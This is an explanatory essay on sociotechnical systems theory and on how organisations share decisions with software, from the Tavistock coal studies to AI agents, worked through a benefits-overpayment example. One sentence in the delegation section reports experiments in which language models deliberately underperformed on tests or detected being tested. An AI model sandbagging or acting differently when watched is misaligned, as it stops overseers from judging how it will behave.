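# How organisations divide decision-making between people and algorithms: the sociotechnical account

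## Sociotechnical systems theory: people and machines designed together

Sociotechnical systems theory is an approach to studying and designing work. It holds that an organisation's people, working arrangements and technology form one system and jointly produce its results. Researchers at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London began developing the theory in British coal mines around 1950, and later writers applied it to factories, offices and computing. It applies to decision-making software because installing such software also changes employees' jobs, whether or not anyone planned the change.

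A benefits agency deciding whether it overpaid a claimant has two records of earnings, one declared by the claimant and one reported by an employer. It must compare them, find the reason for any gap, work out what it owed the claimant each week, and then decide whether to ask for money back. Software can compare millions of records overnight, and it can do the recalculation if programmers have put the benefit rules into it. The reason for the gap is harder to get from a database. The employer may have reported the date of payment instead of the dates of the work, or entered one job twice under two company names. A caseworker can find out by ringing the employer.

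The agency could have a caseworker look into every gap, or only the gaps that claimants dispute, or it could let the software send the debt letter without human review. These are different configurations of the same decision, which means they differ in who or what does each part and in what order. A claimant may owe money under one configuration and nothing under another, even though the software is the same.

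An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns an input into an output, and algorithmic decision-making means passing all or part of a decision to software that runs one. Some of this software follows fixed rules that people write beforehand, such as "if reported earnings exceed declared earnings by more than £50, open a case". Anyone who can read the rules can check the answer.

Developers train a predictive model on thousands of old files whose outcomes the agency already knows. A training program adjusts the model's numerical weights until its outputs fit those outcomes. Given a new file, the model returns a score, such as a 70 per cent chance of an overpayment. The score is based on how similar files turned out, so it does not establish that this claimant was overpaid. Somebody still has to decide how high a score must be before the agency acts.

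AI agents have more latitude. An agent is typically a large language model that is connected to other programs and given a goal. It chooses each step based on the last, and can open the file, request missing payslips, redo the sum and draft the letter. People exercise judgement at a different point in each type of system. Officials do so when they write fixed rules, developers when they choose a model's training cases and the outcome to predict, and managers when they set an agent's goal and permissions and decide who checks its work.

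### The coal studies

The theory began with a puzzle about mechanisation in Britain's newly nationalised coal industry. In the late 1940s productivity was failing to keep up with the increase in machinery, absenteeism averaged 20 per cent, and men were leaving for the factories. Eric Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalled that Ken Bamforth, a former miner on a training fellowship at the Tavistock Institute, found an answer when he went back to the South Yorkshire colliery where he had worked. In a new seam, the Haighmoor, better roof control allowed short coal faces, and the miners had formed groups that exchanged roles and shifts and largely ran themselves. Absence was low and output high, while the industry's usual troubles persisted elsewhere in the pit.

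The miners told the researchers that they had drawn on an older practice. Before mechanisation, small groups had taken responsibility for the whole cycle of getting coal. Longwall mining put large numbers of men in single-task jobs along one long face with conveyors, and supervisors took over the coordination that the groups had done themselves. Trist and Bamforth described the effects in a 1951 paper. According to Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, the older "hand-got" method had encouraged strong bonds among the men, and longwall mining broke up the social structure of the workers it was supposed to benefit. The 1951 paper dealt with conventional longwall working because the regional coal board, fearing a loss of managerial control, had stopped the Haighmoor research and objected to any mention of it.

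Evidence that a different arrangement would do better came later, from Durham, where miners on some longwall faces had developed a "composite" system. Every man had several skills, and the team decided who did which job and shared one pay packet equally. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared a composite face with a conventional one at a neighbouring pit. Both used the same cutting technology and ran a daily cycle over three shifts. Cuttermen undercut the coal, fillers shovelled it on to a conveyor and propped the roof, and pullers then moved the conveyor forward while stonemen extended the tunnels.

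| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the team | 38 | 41 |
| Separate pay groups | 14 | 1 |
| Main tasks per man (average) | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Time on work outside the cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Shifts lost to absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Cycles running late | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks before losing a cut | 12 | 65 |
| Tons per man per shift | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Output as share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

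The researchers traced much of the difference to work that one conventional group made for another. Cuttermen were paid by the yard, so they did not mind leaving coal for the fillers to dig out. Fillers were paid by the ton and took little care over how their roof supports would affect the pullers. Since management paid for the extra work, nobody had much reason to object. Work outside the cycle took 32 per cent of the time, of which only 7 percentage points were unavoidable. On the composite face, a careless man would have made trouble for his own team, and a shift that finished early simply started the next task. Supervision also changed, because deputies had a price list of 170 items to argue over on the conventional face and only seven on the composite face.

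By raw tonnage the composite team produced about half as much again as the conventional team, but its coal was thicker, at 26 inches against 21, and the conventional face had a poorer haulage system. The researchers estimated what each face could have yielded without these differences. The last row of the table, which makes full allowance for the haulage, is the fairest comparison and puts the composite advantage at a little over a fifth. Trist's later summary gave 25 per cent and described the faces as "similar in every respect" except work organisation, although the original report had recorded the differences in coal and haulage. Trist and colleagues had only one face of each kind, and thought the result reliable evidence of the direction of the effect but not of its size. They expected the best conventional faces to beat the worst composite ones. Pay also differed between the two faces,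 and the composite men had selected their own teammates, so this comparison alone cannot show that flexible working caused the higher output.

A second, closer comparison set the composite face beside an adjacent one in the same seam, with the same machinery and pay agreement and an equally experienced, self-selected team. The men on the adjacent face mostly kept to one task and one workplace, whereas the men on the composite face rotated. In ordinary conditions, the rotating team extracted only 2 to 3 per cent more of the available coal. Then the seam thinned, the stone in it increased and the load on each man rose. One-day absences doubled in the fixed-place team but did not change significantly in the rotating one. The rotating men could share the strain, and they took up to three shifts to clear a backlog that the other team tried to clear in one. They also kept their most experienced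 members in the hardest jobs while conditions were bad. The comparison covers only one pair of teams, but it shows that flexibility helped mainly under stress, which an average taken in good months would have hidden.

### Open systems, joint optimisation and Cherns's principles

The Tavistock researchers took the idea of an open system from the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy. An open system keeps a steady state by exchanging things with its surroundings. A coal face, for example, takes in men, props and empty tubs and sends out coal. Similarly, a benefits agency takes in claims and payroll data. If employers change how they report wages, the agency's decisions may go wrong even though nothing inside the agency has changed.

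Fred Emery, an Australian colleague of Trist's at the institute, formulated joint optimisation. Equipment obeys physical laws and people have purposes of their own, but neither can do the organisation's work without the other. According to the theory, as Trist put it, attempts to optimise either side alone leave the whole worse than it could be. An engineer who chooses the technology with the best technical performance, and only then fits the work around it, may get a worse result than someone who chooses both together, because the best technology depends on how the work is organised. For example, software that closes the most cases per hour may be a poor choice for the agency if it leaves caseworkers no record of how it reached a figure that a claimant disputes.

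Joint optimisation was meant to replace the technological imperative, under which managers build whatever organisation the equipment seems to require. TheoryHub's *Socio-Technical Theory* summarises Trist as contrasting the older view of people as dispensable extensions of machines with the newer view of them as a resource to develop.

*F* is difficult to specify because Trist counted both economic performance and job satisfaction as outcomes, and the theory has no rule for trading one against the other. Enid Mumford, in *Socio-Technical Design*, wanted the social and the technical to have equal weight wherever possible, but conceded that people had interpreted the objective in many ways. Joint optimisation is therefore more useful as a warning against designing one side alone than as a method for finding an optimum.

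Trist and Bamforth used the term "responsible autonomy" for the way the self-regulating teams worked, in which a group takes charge of a whole task and governs its own work. The autonomy is never complete, because management still sets the task and supervisors handle matters at the group's boundary, such as supplies and dealings with other departments.

In 1976 Albert Cherns, an associate of the institute, condensed this experience into nine design principles. One, minimal critical specification, is that designers should specify only what is essential. A benefits agency might fix the legal test for a debt and let its caseworkers choose whether to phone or write to an employer. Fixed-rule software makes this principle hard to follow, because programmers have to specify every step before the program can run.

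Another of Cherns's principles, the sociotechnical criterion, concerns variances, or departures from an expected standard. If people cannot eliminate a variance, they should control it as near as possible to its origin, and the group that meets the problem should solve it. A caseworker who spots a misdated payroll entry can correct it with one call. If nobody catches it there, it leads to a wrong debt, then a letter and perhaps an appeal. Emery and colleagues had already turned this idea into a working method at a Norwegian paper mill in 1964. Workers, technicians and supervisors listed each transformation of the material and picked out the variances that most affected output, quality or cost. They then drew up a table showing how far the people concerned could control each one.

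The remaining principles mostly protect these two. Information should go first to the people who must act on it, groups should have more skills than their daily work requires, and boundaries between groups should not stop them sharing knowledge. Employees should take part in the design if the aim is a democratic workplace, and managers who want cooperation should cooperate themselves. Jobs should let people learn and make some decisions of their own. Cherns's last principle, incompletion, is that redesign never stops.

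### Redundancy of parts and redundancy of functions

The demand for surplus skills rests on Fred Emery's argument, in a 1967 essay reissued as *The Next Thirty Years* (2023), that a system needs redundancy to adapt. Without redundancy, its repertoire is fixed and suits only the conditions its designers identified in advance.

A system can become more reliable by carrying spare parts. If each part fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, two parts fail together one time in a hundred and three one time in a thousand. But something must decide which parts to use at any moment, and Emery pointed out that this controller also needs spares if it is to be reliable. Trist saw the same principle behind bureaucracies full of narrow jobs, in which each worker is cheap to replace and quick to train, and supervisors coordinate the work.

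The alternative is redundancy of functions, where each person can do several jobs and the group reassigns its members as conditions change. Control can then stay within the group. The rotating team at Durham is the clearest example. Emery thought this flexibility mattered most in what he called turbulent fields, environments so interconnected that an organisation cannot foresee the effects of its actions. For example, Dutch producers set off a crisis in the national market when they added an anti-spattering chemical to margarine. The argument resembles W. Ross Ashby's requisite variety, the principle that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it must handle.

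The contrast changes what counts as a saving when an organisation considers replacing staff with software. Suppose caseworkers spend most of their day comparing earnings records, which a program could do. They could also recognise an employer whose data are always wrong, or take over by hand when the system failed, but a list of their daily tasks would barely show either ability. Keeping such abilities costs wages and training, so the theory does not justify keeping every post. It does imply that managers should find out what else people can do before removing them. AI agents blur the contrast, since one agent can do many jobs. However, copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, and the usual calculation of how much spare parts improve reliability assumes that the parts fail independently.

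### Computer systems, and the decline of the theory

Mumford and other researchers applied the theory to computing. Future users of a system joined design groups and rethought their department's jobs before it was installed, while systems analysts advised on technical matters. Rolls-Royce, ICI and several British banks and hospitals took part in such projects. At the American computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, a group designed XSEL, an expert system (a program that applies specialists' knowledge) to help sales staff configure computers. Calvin Pava extended the theory to work that has no fixed sequence. Austrom and Ordowich (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems Design for the “Digital Coal Mines”*, credit Pava with treating deliberations, often among people who disagree, as the thing to design.

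By then the movement had passed its peak. Mumford attributed its popularity in the 1970s to labour shortages in expanding industries, where employers feared losing the workers they had. In the 1980s firms turned to cutting costs, and sociotechnical projects looked expensive and risky. Computers made much clerical work more routine, while lean production kept a limited kind of teamwork but standardised the work. Many trade unions had been suspicious of the movement throughout because they saw it as a threat to their influence.

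Trist's own evidence suggests that the teams were fragile even when they raised output. When researchers from his centre at the University of Pennsylvania looked at one very large organisation, only two of the 90 work teams that had existed there over a decade were still running. Recession and layoffs had broken up some, and others faded after the manager who had started them left. The method's survival depended on senior people who were willing to share control.

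Joint optimisation has also drawn criticism from inside the tradition. Merrelyn Emery, a long-standing collaborator of Fred Emery's, argued that the design principles, redundancy of parts and redundancy of functions, had superseded it. The Durham studies lend this some support. The two composite teams had the same machines but shared out the work differently, so comparing them tests a way of organising people, not the choice of technology to suit them. The design principles are also easier to apply, because an observer can find out who assigns the tasks in a workplace, but nobody has a measure of the joint optimum.

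A defender can reply that the machinery stayed the same at Durham but will not in an agency that buys decision software. Mumford distinguished self-managing groups, which have both authority and the means to use it, such as a good information system, from semi-autonomous groups, which have authority but may lack the means. Even versatile caseworkers with full responsibility for debts cannot correct a calculation that the software hides from them. The later history of the mines also supports the defender's reply. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, found that miners' group autonomy outlasted changes in pay and several new technologies, and ended only when managers imposed full automation with surveillance of the work.

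*Sociotechnical systems*, a guide from the engineers' association IEEE, still gives joint optimisation as the theory's core principle. Merrelyn Emery's objection counts against any claim to have found an optimum. It is weaker against the modest version of joint optimisation, in which people design the work and the technology together, because redundancy of functions is a rule for organising people and does not specify what their software should let them see and change.

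## What it means to have agency in a decision

Designing work and software together means settling what people and programs will each contribute to a decision. This assumes that software can contribute something comparable to what a person does, which researchers have disagreed about for decades. Part of the disagreement is over the word "agency", which can mean anything from producing an effect to forming a plan and following it through.

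Decision-making agency is the capacity to affect which option an organisation chooses, by framing the choice, selecting an option, altering it or stopping it. At the benefits agency, whoever picks the payslips that go into a claimant's file frames the choice. A caseworker who concludes that the claimant owes £400 selects an option, a supervisor who cuts the sum to £250 alters it, and a lawyer who holds back the letter stops it. Any of these capacities can exist without the others or go unused.

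Someone or something has agency in a decision if it has more than one response available and the details of the case affect which one it gives. Even a spreadsheet formula meets this definition. Causal influence is much broader. A misdated payroll entry can cause a claimant to get a debt letter, and a power cut can stop the letter from being sent, but neither is a response to her case.

Autonomy means acting without direction or approval at each step. A program that applies a fixed threshold to two million records overnight has a lot of autonomy but very little agency, because its programmers decided every response in advance. A caseworker who needs her supervisor's signature on every letter has little autonomy, but she may largely determine the result if the supervisor sees only the evidence she selected.

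Some definitions of agency also require intention. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) uses the psychologist Albert Bandura's account, in which human agents form plans, anticipate outcomes, regulate their own conduct and reflect on how well they are doing. A formula does none of this, and people disagree about whether a language model does. An organisation can divide a decision without resolving that dispute, because it only needs to know whose contribution changes the result.

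Responsibility is the obligation to answer for what happened. Who should answer for a shared decision is a separate question from who shaped it. For example, a minister may have to answer for a letter that a program sent and no official read.

### Four positions on machine agency

The sociologist Anthony Giddens reserved agency for people. In his structuration theory, social structure consists of rules and resources that people maintain by acting on them. If caseworkers never chase debts under £20, and new recruits pick up the habit, the rule persists although nobody wrote it down. Giddens defines agency as the ability to make a difference, intended or not. Rose and Truex explain in *Machine Agency as Perceived Autonomy* that machines lack agency in this theory because it depends on understanding the rules, which only people do. Technology is therefore a resource that extends or limits what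 people can do.

Stephen Barley's 1986 study of hospital scanners is standard evidence for this approach. Orlikowski (2009) recounts in *The Sociomateriality of Organizational Life* that two hospitals installed the same kind of CT scanner, but radiologists and technicians took it up differently, and power shifted in different ways. The scanner alone did not determine the outcome, but it could still have had agency. The same manager might also have different effects in two hospitals, and nobody would conclude from this that the manager had no agency.

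In Giddens's view, managers can allocate tasks to software, but agency only moves between people. A debt formula, for example, shifts agency from caseworkers to programmers and policy staff. This view of automation is useful because it directs attention to who gained agency. Rose and Truex object that the theory cannot explain why computer systems seem to have such profound consequences if they are only resources.

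In actor-network theory, which Michel Callon and Bruno Latour developed in the 1980s, people and things acquire their characteristics through their relations with one another, so researchers should describe both in the same terms. For example, a council can slow drivers down by posting a police officer or installing a speed bump. *Artifacts that Organize* (2012) applies Latour's idea of delegation to the Open Science Grid, a computing network that research institutions share. It argues that automating coordination not only rearranges an organisation's work but also redistributes responsibility for its decisions.

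One reason to treat people and things alike is that researchers otherwise overlook the things. Orlikowski cites a survey of four leading American journals in which only 2.8 per cent of a decade's articles dealt with technology and organisations. The objection is that people and things differ. Unlike a speed bump, a police officer can wave an ambulance through at speed. Equal treatment is a sensible way to begin an inquiry, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a finding. A researcher using the theory can trace who or what changed everyone else's behaviour. The researcher can also describe an allocation of agency as lasting only while the network holds together, and the network may break up if employers change how they report wages.

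Wanda Orlikowski's own position, sociomateriality, is more radical. She argues that both of the main traditions in management research assume that people and technology are separate things that later affect each other. One tradition treats technology as an outside force, and the other as a product of human interpretation. Her counterexample is a virtual office at the computer company Sun Microsystems. Three colleagues in Massachusetts, California and Washington State each operate an on-screen figure, and the figures stand together at a virtual screen to discuss and edit a design. In her view, the software is part of what collaborating consists of in that office, rather than an aid to a collaboration that already existed. The capacity to act therefore belongs to the whole practice.

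Orlikowski draws on the philosopher Karen Barad, who holds that practices produce the boundaries between things. Barad calls drawing such a boundary an "agential cut". A cut is local, meaning that another practice could produce a different boundary.

Barad's argument makes it senseless to ask what fraction of an organisation's agency the software has, just as no measurement could settle how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. But one can say how much the area would grow if the rectangle were an inch wider, and the benefits agency can likewise compare a practice in which caseworkers ring employers with one in which they do not. Organisations also draw boundaries of their own, using logins, signatures and approval buttons to separate what an employee did from what a program did. Someone who accepts Barad's argument can still ask who drew a boundary and what it leaves out. An approval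 log, for instance, will contain the clerk's click but perhaps not the ranking that put the case at the top of her screen.

According to sociomateriality, people and algorithms have no shares of agency until someone arranges the work, and organisations are free to choose between arrangements. But the theory gives them little help in choosing, because an official who has to prevent another wrong debt needs to know which rule, screen or job to change.

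The remaining position is that agency comes in degrees and that people can delegate it. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, apply this to AI agents, proposing that developers grant authority in tiers and specify how control returns to people. Allocation is then fairly literal, since a manager can let a program draft a letter but not send it, or let it send only letters that involve less than a certain sum.

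However, these degrees do not add up to a single quantity. One program might assemble all the evidence but have no power to send anything, while another might send letters using only the evidence people give it, and there is no common scale for ranking their agency. The graded view is still the most useful of the four for dividing up a decision, provided one specifies which capacity is moving. It can also incorporate the question, from structuration theory, of which people gained.

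### Baird and Maruping's delegation framework

In 2021 the information systems researchers Aaron Baird and Likoebe Maruping worked out a detailed version of the graded view. Most research in their field had asked how people use systems, and treated the system as a passive tool that a user directs towards a goal. Baird and Maruping rejected this assumption of human primacy because newer systems can initiate actions, take on tasks with ambiguous requirements and look for the best outcome under uncertainty. A person who hands over such a task is more like a client hiring an accountant than a carpenter using a hammer. Baird and Maruping therefore proposed studying delegation, which they defined as transferring rights and responsibilities for a task and its outcome.

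They described four types of agentic system. Reflexive systems respond to a stimulus in a set way. Supervisory systems compare events with a norm and flag or correct departures from it. Anticipatory systems predict what someone will need, and prescriptive systems recommend a course of action or carry it out. A current AI agent could do all four in one overpayment case, so the types now work better as descriptions of functions than of products.

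The framework in Svensson and Keller's *Agentic Relationship Dynamics in Human-AI Collaboration* begins with one person and one system. Each has preferences, a role and endowments, which are assets and capabilities such as a caseworker's knowledge of local employers or the data behind a model. The delegator transfers rights and responsibilities, and the proxy accepts them. Either party can take either role.

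A task may require thought, digital operations or physical action, and tasks differ in how complex they are and whether they break down into parts. The surrounding situation also affects the relationship, through outside incentives, how stable the requirements are, and how far the parties can observe and control what happens.

Delegation then takes place through three mechanisms:

- **Appraisal.** The parties assess each other's endowments against their own. A caseworker might judge that an agent recalculates entitlements better than she does but is worse at explaining odd payslips.
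- **Distribution.** Rights and responsibilities pass across, either in a straight transfer or after negotiation, and usually with rules attached. The caseworker might let the agent request documents but not contact the claimant.
- **Coordination.** The parties monitor progress and revise the rules, which costs time and attention. It depends on accountability, on each party being able to predict the other, and on a common understanding of the task.

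The task ends in success, partial progress or failure, and the outcome affects the next appraisal. If the agent mishandles three payslips from the same employer, the caseworker may take those cases back.

Delegation can also run from software to people. Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Task delegation from AI to humans*, give the example of breast-cancer screening software from the company Vara. The software assesses each mammogram, deals automatically with those it classifies with high certainty, and refers the rest to a radiologist, so the software determines which scans the radiologist reads.

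The two directions may not be symmetrical. Svensson and Keller interviewed 17 students on a Swedish degree course who had used ChatGPT for programming assignments. Rights and responsibilities had passed only from student to chatbot, and the chatbots did no more in return than occasionally ask for clarification. However, the sample was small, one researcher was also the students' teacher, and the chatbots were not comparable to today's agents.

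More recent systems often reverse the direction. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reports that agents ask people for missing information, credentials, and approval of irreversible actions. It describes this as escalation, which falls short of delegating a whole job, and it found no general protocol for recruiting, paying and checking human workers among the systems it examined. Handing a case back is different from having the right to assign someone work. In the screening example, the software routes the scans, but some person or institution had to decide how much certainty was enough.

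The framework's central claim still fits the agents of 2025 and 2026 well. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) contrasts earlier automation, which worked within fixed sets of actions, with agents that interpret vague instructions and so have more discretion over how to carry them out. Holldack, Banh and Strobel (2026), in *Agentic information systems*, likewise question human primacy on the grounds that current systems decide independently, act in unstructured environments and delegate to people.

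The model of one person paired with one system fits less well when the person delegates to an agent that delegates to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes such chains using an idea from organisation theory, the zone of indifference, which is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. If every agent in a chain has a wide zone, a slight misreading at the top can pass down the whole chain without any agent questioning it. The caseworker in such a chain has appraised only the first agent.

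The framework also leaves out developers. A literature-based study in *Selected Papers of the IRIS* (2023) found that they influence an agentic system's attributes, its later evolution and the mechanisms of delegation. This matters for the agent's "preferences", which in software largely result from training. Appraisal is also harder than the framework suggests. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which leading language models deliberately underperformed on tests or detected that they were being tested. A manager who appraises an agent by its test results may therefore misjudge how it will behave at work.

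### Formal and real authority

The delegation framework concerns rights that are transferred, but a person can also keep a right and lose control. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but often have limited control over it.

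What separates the two is information. In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose among several projects, and neither knows at first what the projects are worth. By making an effort, the superior learns this with probability *p* and the subordinate with probability *q*. If the superior is informed, she picks her favourite project, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, worth on average *aB* to her, where *a* is a number up to 1 that measures how well their interests match. She accepts it, because she still expects to gain and might do worse by choosing blindly. Her expected payoff is

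*pB* + (1 − *p*)*qaB* − the cost of her effort.

A subordinate has real authority when he is informed and his superior is not. If the superior is informed with probability *p* and the subordinate with probability *q*, this happens with probability (1 − *p*)*q*. Suppose a benefits official properly investigates one case in ten, and her software always has a recommendation. Then *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 1, so the software's recommendation settles 90 per cent of cases, even though the official has the right to reject any recommendation.

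In the model, better software also weakens the incentive to check it. The gain from a small increase in *p* is (1 − *aq*)*B*. With *q* at 1, raising *a* from 0.6 to 0.95 cuts this gain from 0.4*B* to 0.05*B*. Even an official who has no automation bias and weighs the effort of checking against its benefit perfectly would therefore check less. Overload and urgent deadlines also discourage checking, because they make it harder for her to become informed.

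Not all of the theory applies to software. Aghion and Tirole favour giving away formal authority mainly because a subordinate works harder to find good projects when he knows that nobody will overrule him. Rejecting a program's output does not reduce its effort, but caseworkers might try less hard if software or managers regularly override their findings. The subordinate in the model also has private interests, such as his career. Software does not, so a mismatch between its output and the organisation's goals needs a different explanation, for instance that developers trained it to predict the wrong outcome.

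### Three test cases

Suppose two clerks have each approved their last thousand recommendations. One reads each file, knows the local employers and has found nothing wrong. The other has a minute per case and sees only the name and the sum. Both have formal authority and can stop a letter by withholding approval. But the hurried clerk has no way of knowing when to stop one, so she could change the results only by rejecting cases more or less at random.

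When an organisation relies on a person's decision-making agency as a safeguard, the definition of that agency must therefore require that she can change the outcome because of something in the case, not just that she can change it. Slipping some known errors into the two clerks' queues would probably distinguish them, but an approval rate cannot. Giddens would correctly count both as agents, although this does not help the claimant. Orlikowski's approach is more useful here because it treats the screen and the time limit as part of approving. On that view, replacing the hurried clerk with a more conscientious one might make no difference.

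The second case is a fixed formula that managers wrote, such as the rule that opens a case when the gap in earnings exceeds £50. Rose and Truex discuss a similar puzzle about an office program that users found too slow. To someone who sees only the program in use, the slowness seems to be a property of the technology that makes people dissatisfied, but someone who looks at its history finds that people made decisions about hardware, networks and programming, which they could in principle reverse. Rose and Truex conclude that machine agency is a system's perceived autonomy from the people who developed it.

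This seems right for the formula. A clerk applying the £50 rule by hand would open the same cases, but different managers would have written a rule that opened different ones. The formula selects the cases, but the managers exercised agency once, when they set the rule in advance for claimants they had never met. "In principle" is an important qualifier, though, because if the managers have left and nobody knows why the figure is £50, tracing it back to them identifies who decided but not who can now correct it.

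The total amount of agency in an organisation can also change, as it did when the formula was introduced. Before then, a caseworker who noticed that an employer always misdated its payroll could leave the case closed. Afterwards she could not, and neither the formula nor the managers could do so in her place. The managers gained more control over the general rule, but the organisation as a whole became less able to respond to particular cases.

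The third case is an AI agent told to resolve earnings discrepancies and allowed to do everything except send the final letter. It decides which payslips to request, which explanations to pursue and when it has enough information. Less of this can be traced back to people than with the formula. Developers trained the model and a manager set its goal and permissions, but none of them decided to request March's payslip rather than April's. The agent has considerable agency in framing the decision, whether or not it has intentions.

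Keeping the last step for a person is a natural way to preserve human agency. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) distinguished how much work an AI should do from who should keep authority over consequential decisions, and the study suggests letting users set approval checkpoints. A checkpoint is especially valuable before an irreversible step. Tomašev and colleagues classify sending an email as irreversible, unlike drafting one.

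Aghion and Tirole describe an alternative called contingent delegation, in which a subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can reverse the action at some cost. The superior will do so only when the loss from letting the action stand exceeds that cost, so small errors remain. A benefits agency might not reopen a case over a £60 mistake, although the mistake could matter a great deal to the claimant.

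An official who only gives approval at the end still leaves the agent to frame the case, and the file may not show her what went wrong. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a paper on financial research, describes a gap between what an AI analyst can retrieve from a document and what affects its judgement. A model may quote a loan condition word for word from a hundred-page filing and then make a recommendation that does not reflect it, though a user who sees the quotation will reasonably assume that it does. Similarly, an official who finds the right payslip in the file may conclude that the agent took it into account. To have real authority over the debt, she would need the time and access to redo the calculation or ring the employer, and the right to withhold the letter.

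## Configurations: how one decision is divided among people and software

Withholding a letter is only one way to change what a claimant ends up owing. A configuration divides the eight parts of an overpayment decision among people and software: gathering the data, framing the options, recommending one, choosing, carrying out the choice, checking it, hearing any appeal, and changing the rules for later cases.

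Some parts of a decision are easy to overlook. Framing determines the options before anyone chooses, so a screen that offers only "owes £150" and "owes nothing" leaves out "ring the employer". Checks and appeals both review a past decision, but the agency starts a check, while an appeal depends on the claimant noticing that something is wrong and knowing how to object. Changing the rules is the only part that stops the same error from recurring, but it doesn't help the current claimant unless someone also reopens her file. One person may be responsible for several parts, and an agency may leave a part unassigned.

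Describing a decision as automated or not leaves out most of how people and software divide the work. Management researchers often distinguish automation, in which software takes over a task, from augmentation, in which people and software work on it together. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Schröder, Constantiou and colleagues (2022) applied the distinction to Plant Jammer, a Danish company with 11 employees whose app generates vegetarian recipes. They identified five tasks in making a recipe, three of which involved both automation and augmentation. To choose ingredients, for example, the software listed 1,800 of them from 3 million recipes, and a food scientist then picked out the most common. A customer might call the service fully automated, although the scientist had helped decide what it could suggest. Because the researchers studied only one small firm, their case doesn't show how often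 tasks fit neither label alone.

### One debt in four configurations

Suppose a benefit falls by 50p for every pound a claimant earns above £100 in a week. A claimant earns £100 in each of four weeks and declares it correctly. Her employer pays her the whole £400 in the fourth week and reports it under that date. Software that treats the date of payment as the date of the work finds £300 of excess earnings and calculates an overpayment of £150, although she owes nothing.

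The table shows this case in four configurations. In each, an appeals officer hears objections, and managers can change the rule about dates.

| | Investigation | Approval | Automatic letters | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers data | Software matches records, caseworker rings employer | Software matches records | Software matches records | Agent matches records and requests payslips |
| Frames the options | Caseworker | Programmers, through the screen | Programmers, through the rule | Agent |
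| Recommends | No separate step | Software | No separate step | No separate step |
| Chooses | Caseworker | Caseworker | Software | Agent, for debts up to £200 |
| Sends the letter | Caseworker | Software | Software | Agent |
| Checks | Supervisor, monthly sample | Supervisor, monthly sample | Nobody | Caseworker, weekly sample |
| Where someone or something could notice the wrong date | On the phone, before any letter | On the screen, if it shows the dates of the work | At home, when the claimant reads the letter | In the payslip, before the letter, or later in the sample |
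| Who or what could correct this debt | Caseworker | Caseworker, by rejecting it | Appeals officer, if the claimant objects | Agent before the letter, caseworker or appeals officer afterwards |

Having a caseworker approve letters is better than sending them automatically only if the caseworker's screen shows when the claimant did the work. Without those dates, the claimant is the first person likely to notice the mistake under either configuration. She may not realise that the dates matter, or she may pay the £150 to avoid trouble.

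The agent does more of the work than the software does in the approval configuration, but it has an earlier chance to find the error because it can ask for the payslip. However, if it misreads one payslip, it may misread those of everyone else who works for that employer, and the weekly sample may not include any of those payslips.

Correcting a debt also leaves the rule that produced it unchanged. If a caseworker correctly resolves twenty of these cases by phone, the software will open another twenty next month. With automatic letters, managers might find the pattern if someone sorted successful appeals by employer, but nobody in the table has that job. A configuration therefore needs a way for the people who correct cases to report recurring errors to the people who can change the rules.

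Everyone involved also has to know which part of the decision is theirs at any given moment. *The Lifecycle of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (Marabelli, Newell and Handunge, 2021) discusses the crash of Air France flight 447, which killed 228 people. In their account, the aircraft's systems did not show the two pilots which of them was in control. The stall warning also stopped when the nose rose so steeply that the software rejected the readings as invalid, and started again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. A benefits agency could make a similar mistake if caseworkers assumed that the software agent had contacted the employer, while the managers who set it up assumed that caseworkers would.

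### Levels and stages of automation

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long used a ten-point scale of automation. At the bottom, a person does everything. At successive levels above that, the computer narrows the options, suggests one, or carries one out if the person approves. Higher still, it acts unless the person objects in time, or acts and reports afterwards. At the top, it acts without involving the person at all.

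A single scale of automation cannot describe software that collects all the evidence but decides nothing. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore gives separate levels to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In the approval configuration, software does nearly all the acquisition and analysis, but selection is in the middle of the scale because a caseworker must approve the action. In the investigation configuration, only acquisition is automated at all.

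The model is meant to help designers choose a level of automation for each function. The main test of a proposed level is its effect on the person, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action are secondary tests.

Separate levels also weaken the assumption that more automation always means less human control. If software fetched the payslips before the caseworker rang the employer, she would know what to ask and so have more control over the result.

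However, automatic letters and the agent get almost the same profile, with all four functions near the top, although the letters follow a fixed rule and the agent decides which documents to request. The model also leaves out the appeals officer and the managers who change the rules. It would put a clerk who reads every file at the same level as one who has a minute per case. In their reply to the researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, because outcomes probably depend on more than how a person processes information.

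### Who develops the protocol and who selects the action

The difference between a fixed rule and an agent is central to another classification. Murray, Rhymer and Sirmon (2021), in *Humans and Technology*, classify arrangements by who develops the protocol (the procedure for a type of case) and who selects the action in a particular case. They call agency that people and technology exercise together "conjoined agency" and name four forms of it.

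| | People select the action | Technology selects the action |
|---|---|---|
| People develop the protocol | Assisting | Arresting |
| Technology develops the protocol | Augmenting | Automating |

A spreadsheet assists a caseworker. A rule that managers wrote and software enforces is arresting, because it holds everyone to the procedure regardless of the case. A predictive model augments a caseworker who uses its scores to decide which files to open, because the model's scoring procedure came from training. The same model is automating if it sends the letters.

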